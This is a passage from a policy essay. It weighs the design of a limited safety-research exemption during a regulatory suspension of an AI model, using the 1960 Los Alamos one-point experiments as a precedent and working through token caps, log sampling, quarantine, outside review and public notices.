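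Los Alamos carried out 35 of these experiments, starting in January 1960. The largest released as much energy as four-tenths of a pound of high explosive, about ten times as much as any other. The results showed that one weapon needed a safer design, which the laboratory had luckily tested in full before the suspension. When a bomber later crashed at Palomares in Spain, the high explosive in one of its weapons detonated without causing a nuclear explosion. Thorn and Westervelt estimate that the risk of a significant nuclear explosion would have been more than a thousand times higher without the design change, but they don't show the calculation.

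The limit was good because it applied directly to the danger, nuclear energy, so nobody had to judge the physicists' motives. The physicists could also approach the limit gradually, using each result to plan the next shot. Investigators could do the same by starting with partial replays and simulated tool replies, and moving to longer runs only after checking the results.

Still, the exemption had uses beyond safety. The laboratory used the same technique to collect data on nuclear materials, partly because poor data had made the safety problem hard to predict. The work also restored some of the expertise needed for full testing, which the United States resumed after the Soviet Union did in September 1961. The programme preserved a weapons capability even though each experiment was strictly limited.

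The secrecy was a greater weakness. Officials decided among themselves that the experiments were "not a nuclear weapon test" under the suspension, and prepared an announcement to use only if necessary. Almost nobody outside Los Alamos noticed the programme until a former presidential adviser discussed it in a memoir more than a decade later, so no outsider could check at the time that the laboratory had kept to the one-pound limit. During test-ban negotiations under President Carter, US officials settled on allowing similar experiments of up to 100 pounds. Most people in that debate did not know about the earlier experiments.

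For another weapon, the limited experiments identified a safe design but could not show that it would work, so the weapon had to wait until full testing resumed. An AI exemption could fail in the same way if it let researchers find a flaw but not run enough tests to confirm that a repair worked.

### A worked limit on computing

The nearest equivalent for AI is a cap on staff use of the model. Suppose an order allows 100 million tokens a day, counting both input and output. At 5,000 tokens a run, that permits 20,000 runs a day. If red-teamers use 3,000 of them, the other 17,000 are enough to replay about 113 incidents 150 times each.

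That is less generous than it sounds, because the agents in real incidents worked for hours. The table varies the length of the replays and keeps the 3,000 red-team attempts at 5,000 tokens each, or 15 million tokens in total.

| Tokens per replay | Replays possible per day | Incidents replayed 150 times |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 17,000 | 113 |
| 50,000 | 1,700 | 11 |
| 100,000 | 850 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 85 | None; one incident takes almost two days |

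If the red-team attempts also needed 100,000 tokens each, they would use the whole allowance for three days. Testing for false alarms on 47,000 ordinary conversations of 5,000 tokens each takes 235 million tokens for each version of a safeguard, more than two days' allowance. A total of 3 billion tokens over 30 days would suit this work better than a daily limit, because the team could use more on some days than others. Emergency monitoring needs a separate allowance, because a monitor that processes a million transcripts a day at 5,000 tokens each uses 5 billion tokens a day.

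Token counts are a much worse measure of danger than pounds of explosive, because a single run can break into a company's systems and a single short answer can help someone make a weapon. The computing limit mainly restricts how much other work can fit under the exemption, while isolation has to contain the danger.

A limit of 100 million tokens a day still leaves room for abuse. In the 2025 experiment on substitutes for red-teaming, researchers trained one model to imitate another using 52,000 answers. If an answer averages 500 tokens, that many would take 26 million tokens, about a quarter of one day's allowance. If the regulator relied on the limit alone, a lab could use the suspended model to train a replacement.

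The regulator should calculate the limit from the approved studies, with some margin for failed runs, rather than pick a round number for researchers to fill. It should then compare planned with actual use, as the judges in the whaling case did. But it should not automatically cut an allowance that goes unused, or staff will have a reason to waste tokens at the end of each week.

### Other controls and their costs

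Full logs need little storage but take a long time to read. At four bytes a token, 100 million tokens take up 400 megabytes. If a person needed five minutes per run, reading 20,000 runs a day would take 1,667 hours of work daily. Reviewers could read a random sample instead. If 1 percent of the runs are unrelated to the approved studies, a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them, and three or four people could read it in a day. Sampling won't help if staff disguise product work as a convincing safety experiment.

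Keeping exempt staff away from product work makes it harder to relabel that work as safety work, but the people who understand a safeguard best may also be the ones who build the product. The rule has to continue for a while after the suspension, because staff will still know what they learned during it. For the 30 people in the model clause, a further 30 days would take up to 900 person-days from their other work. A small lab may not have enough experts to staff safety and product work separately.

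Quarantine keeps code, transcripts and altered models on the isolated machines until a reviewer releases them. It is the best protection against the lab using these outputs to train its next model. The lab should also give inspectors a fingerprint of every quarantined file so that they can search later training data for copies, though an exact search would miss a reworded transcript. Quarantine also delays the sharing of findings, which becomes dangerous if researchers have found a flaw that other companies' models share. Researchers should be able to send out a short written warning within hours, even while the data behind it stays in quarantine.

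Outside reviewers can apply the whaling test to each plan before work starts. Like outside supervisors, they need scarce expertise, here to judge whether 3,000 runs is reasonable. Review also delays the first experiment, so a regulator should require advance approval only for work that could create a more dangerous model or send data out. For routine replays within the limit, the lab could file its plan and begin.

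Publishing a notice of each use of the exemption would have helped with the nuclear experiments. The notice could give the study's question, the number of runs and tokens, and the result. It takes little time to write, but it could reveal to attackers where a safeguard is weak, so the lab could publish the totals at once and the technical details after fixing the weakness. The lab should also report when a study finds nothing of note, because a series of such notices is a good reason to question the next renewal.

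Individual studies should expire, as well as the order itself. A study could end after two weeks or when it uses up its allowance, unless the team shows what it has learned and what it still needs. This would create paperwork and might interrupt an experiment near its end. A few days' grace for runs already under way would make such interruptions less likely without letting a new study begin.

### When the controls stop the research

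Together, these controls could leave an exemption that nobody can use. Suppose each new version of an experiment needs outside approval, and each approval takes 72 hours. A team that revises its experiment four times needs five approvals, which take 15 days. That would have used up most of the 18-day suspension in June, before any time for the experiments themselves. The engineer who understands the safeguard may also have declined to join the exempt team because it would mean months away from other work.

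If an exemption blocks the safety work it was meant to allow, the failure is hard to see from outside. An inspector would find clean logs, no unexplained file transfers and almost no runs. Officials also have a reason to prefer this failure to abuse of the exemption, since the public may blame them for an abuse they approved but will rarely hear about a study that never happened.

A regulator should record refused, delayed and abandoned studies as carefully as violations. If a team has used only a small part of its allowance after two weeks, officials should ask the researchers what is holding them up before concluding that the allowance was too large.
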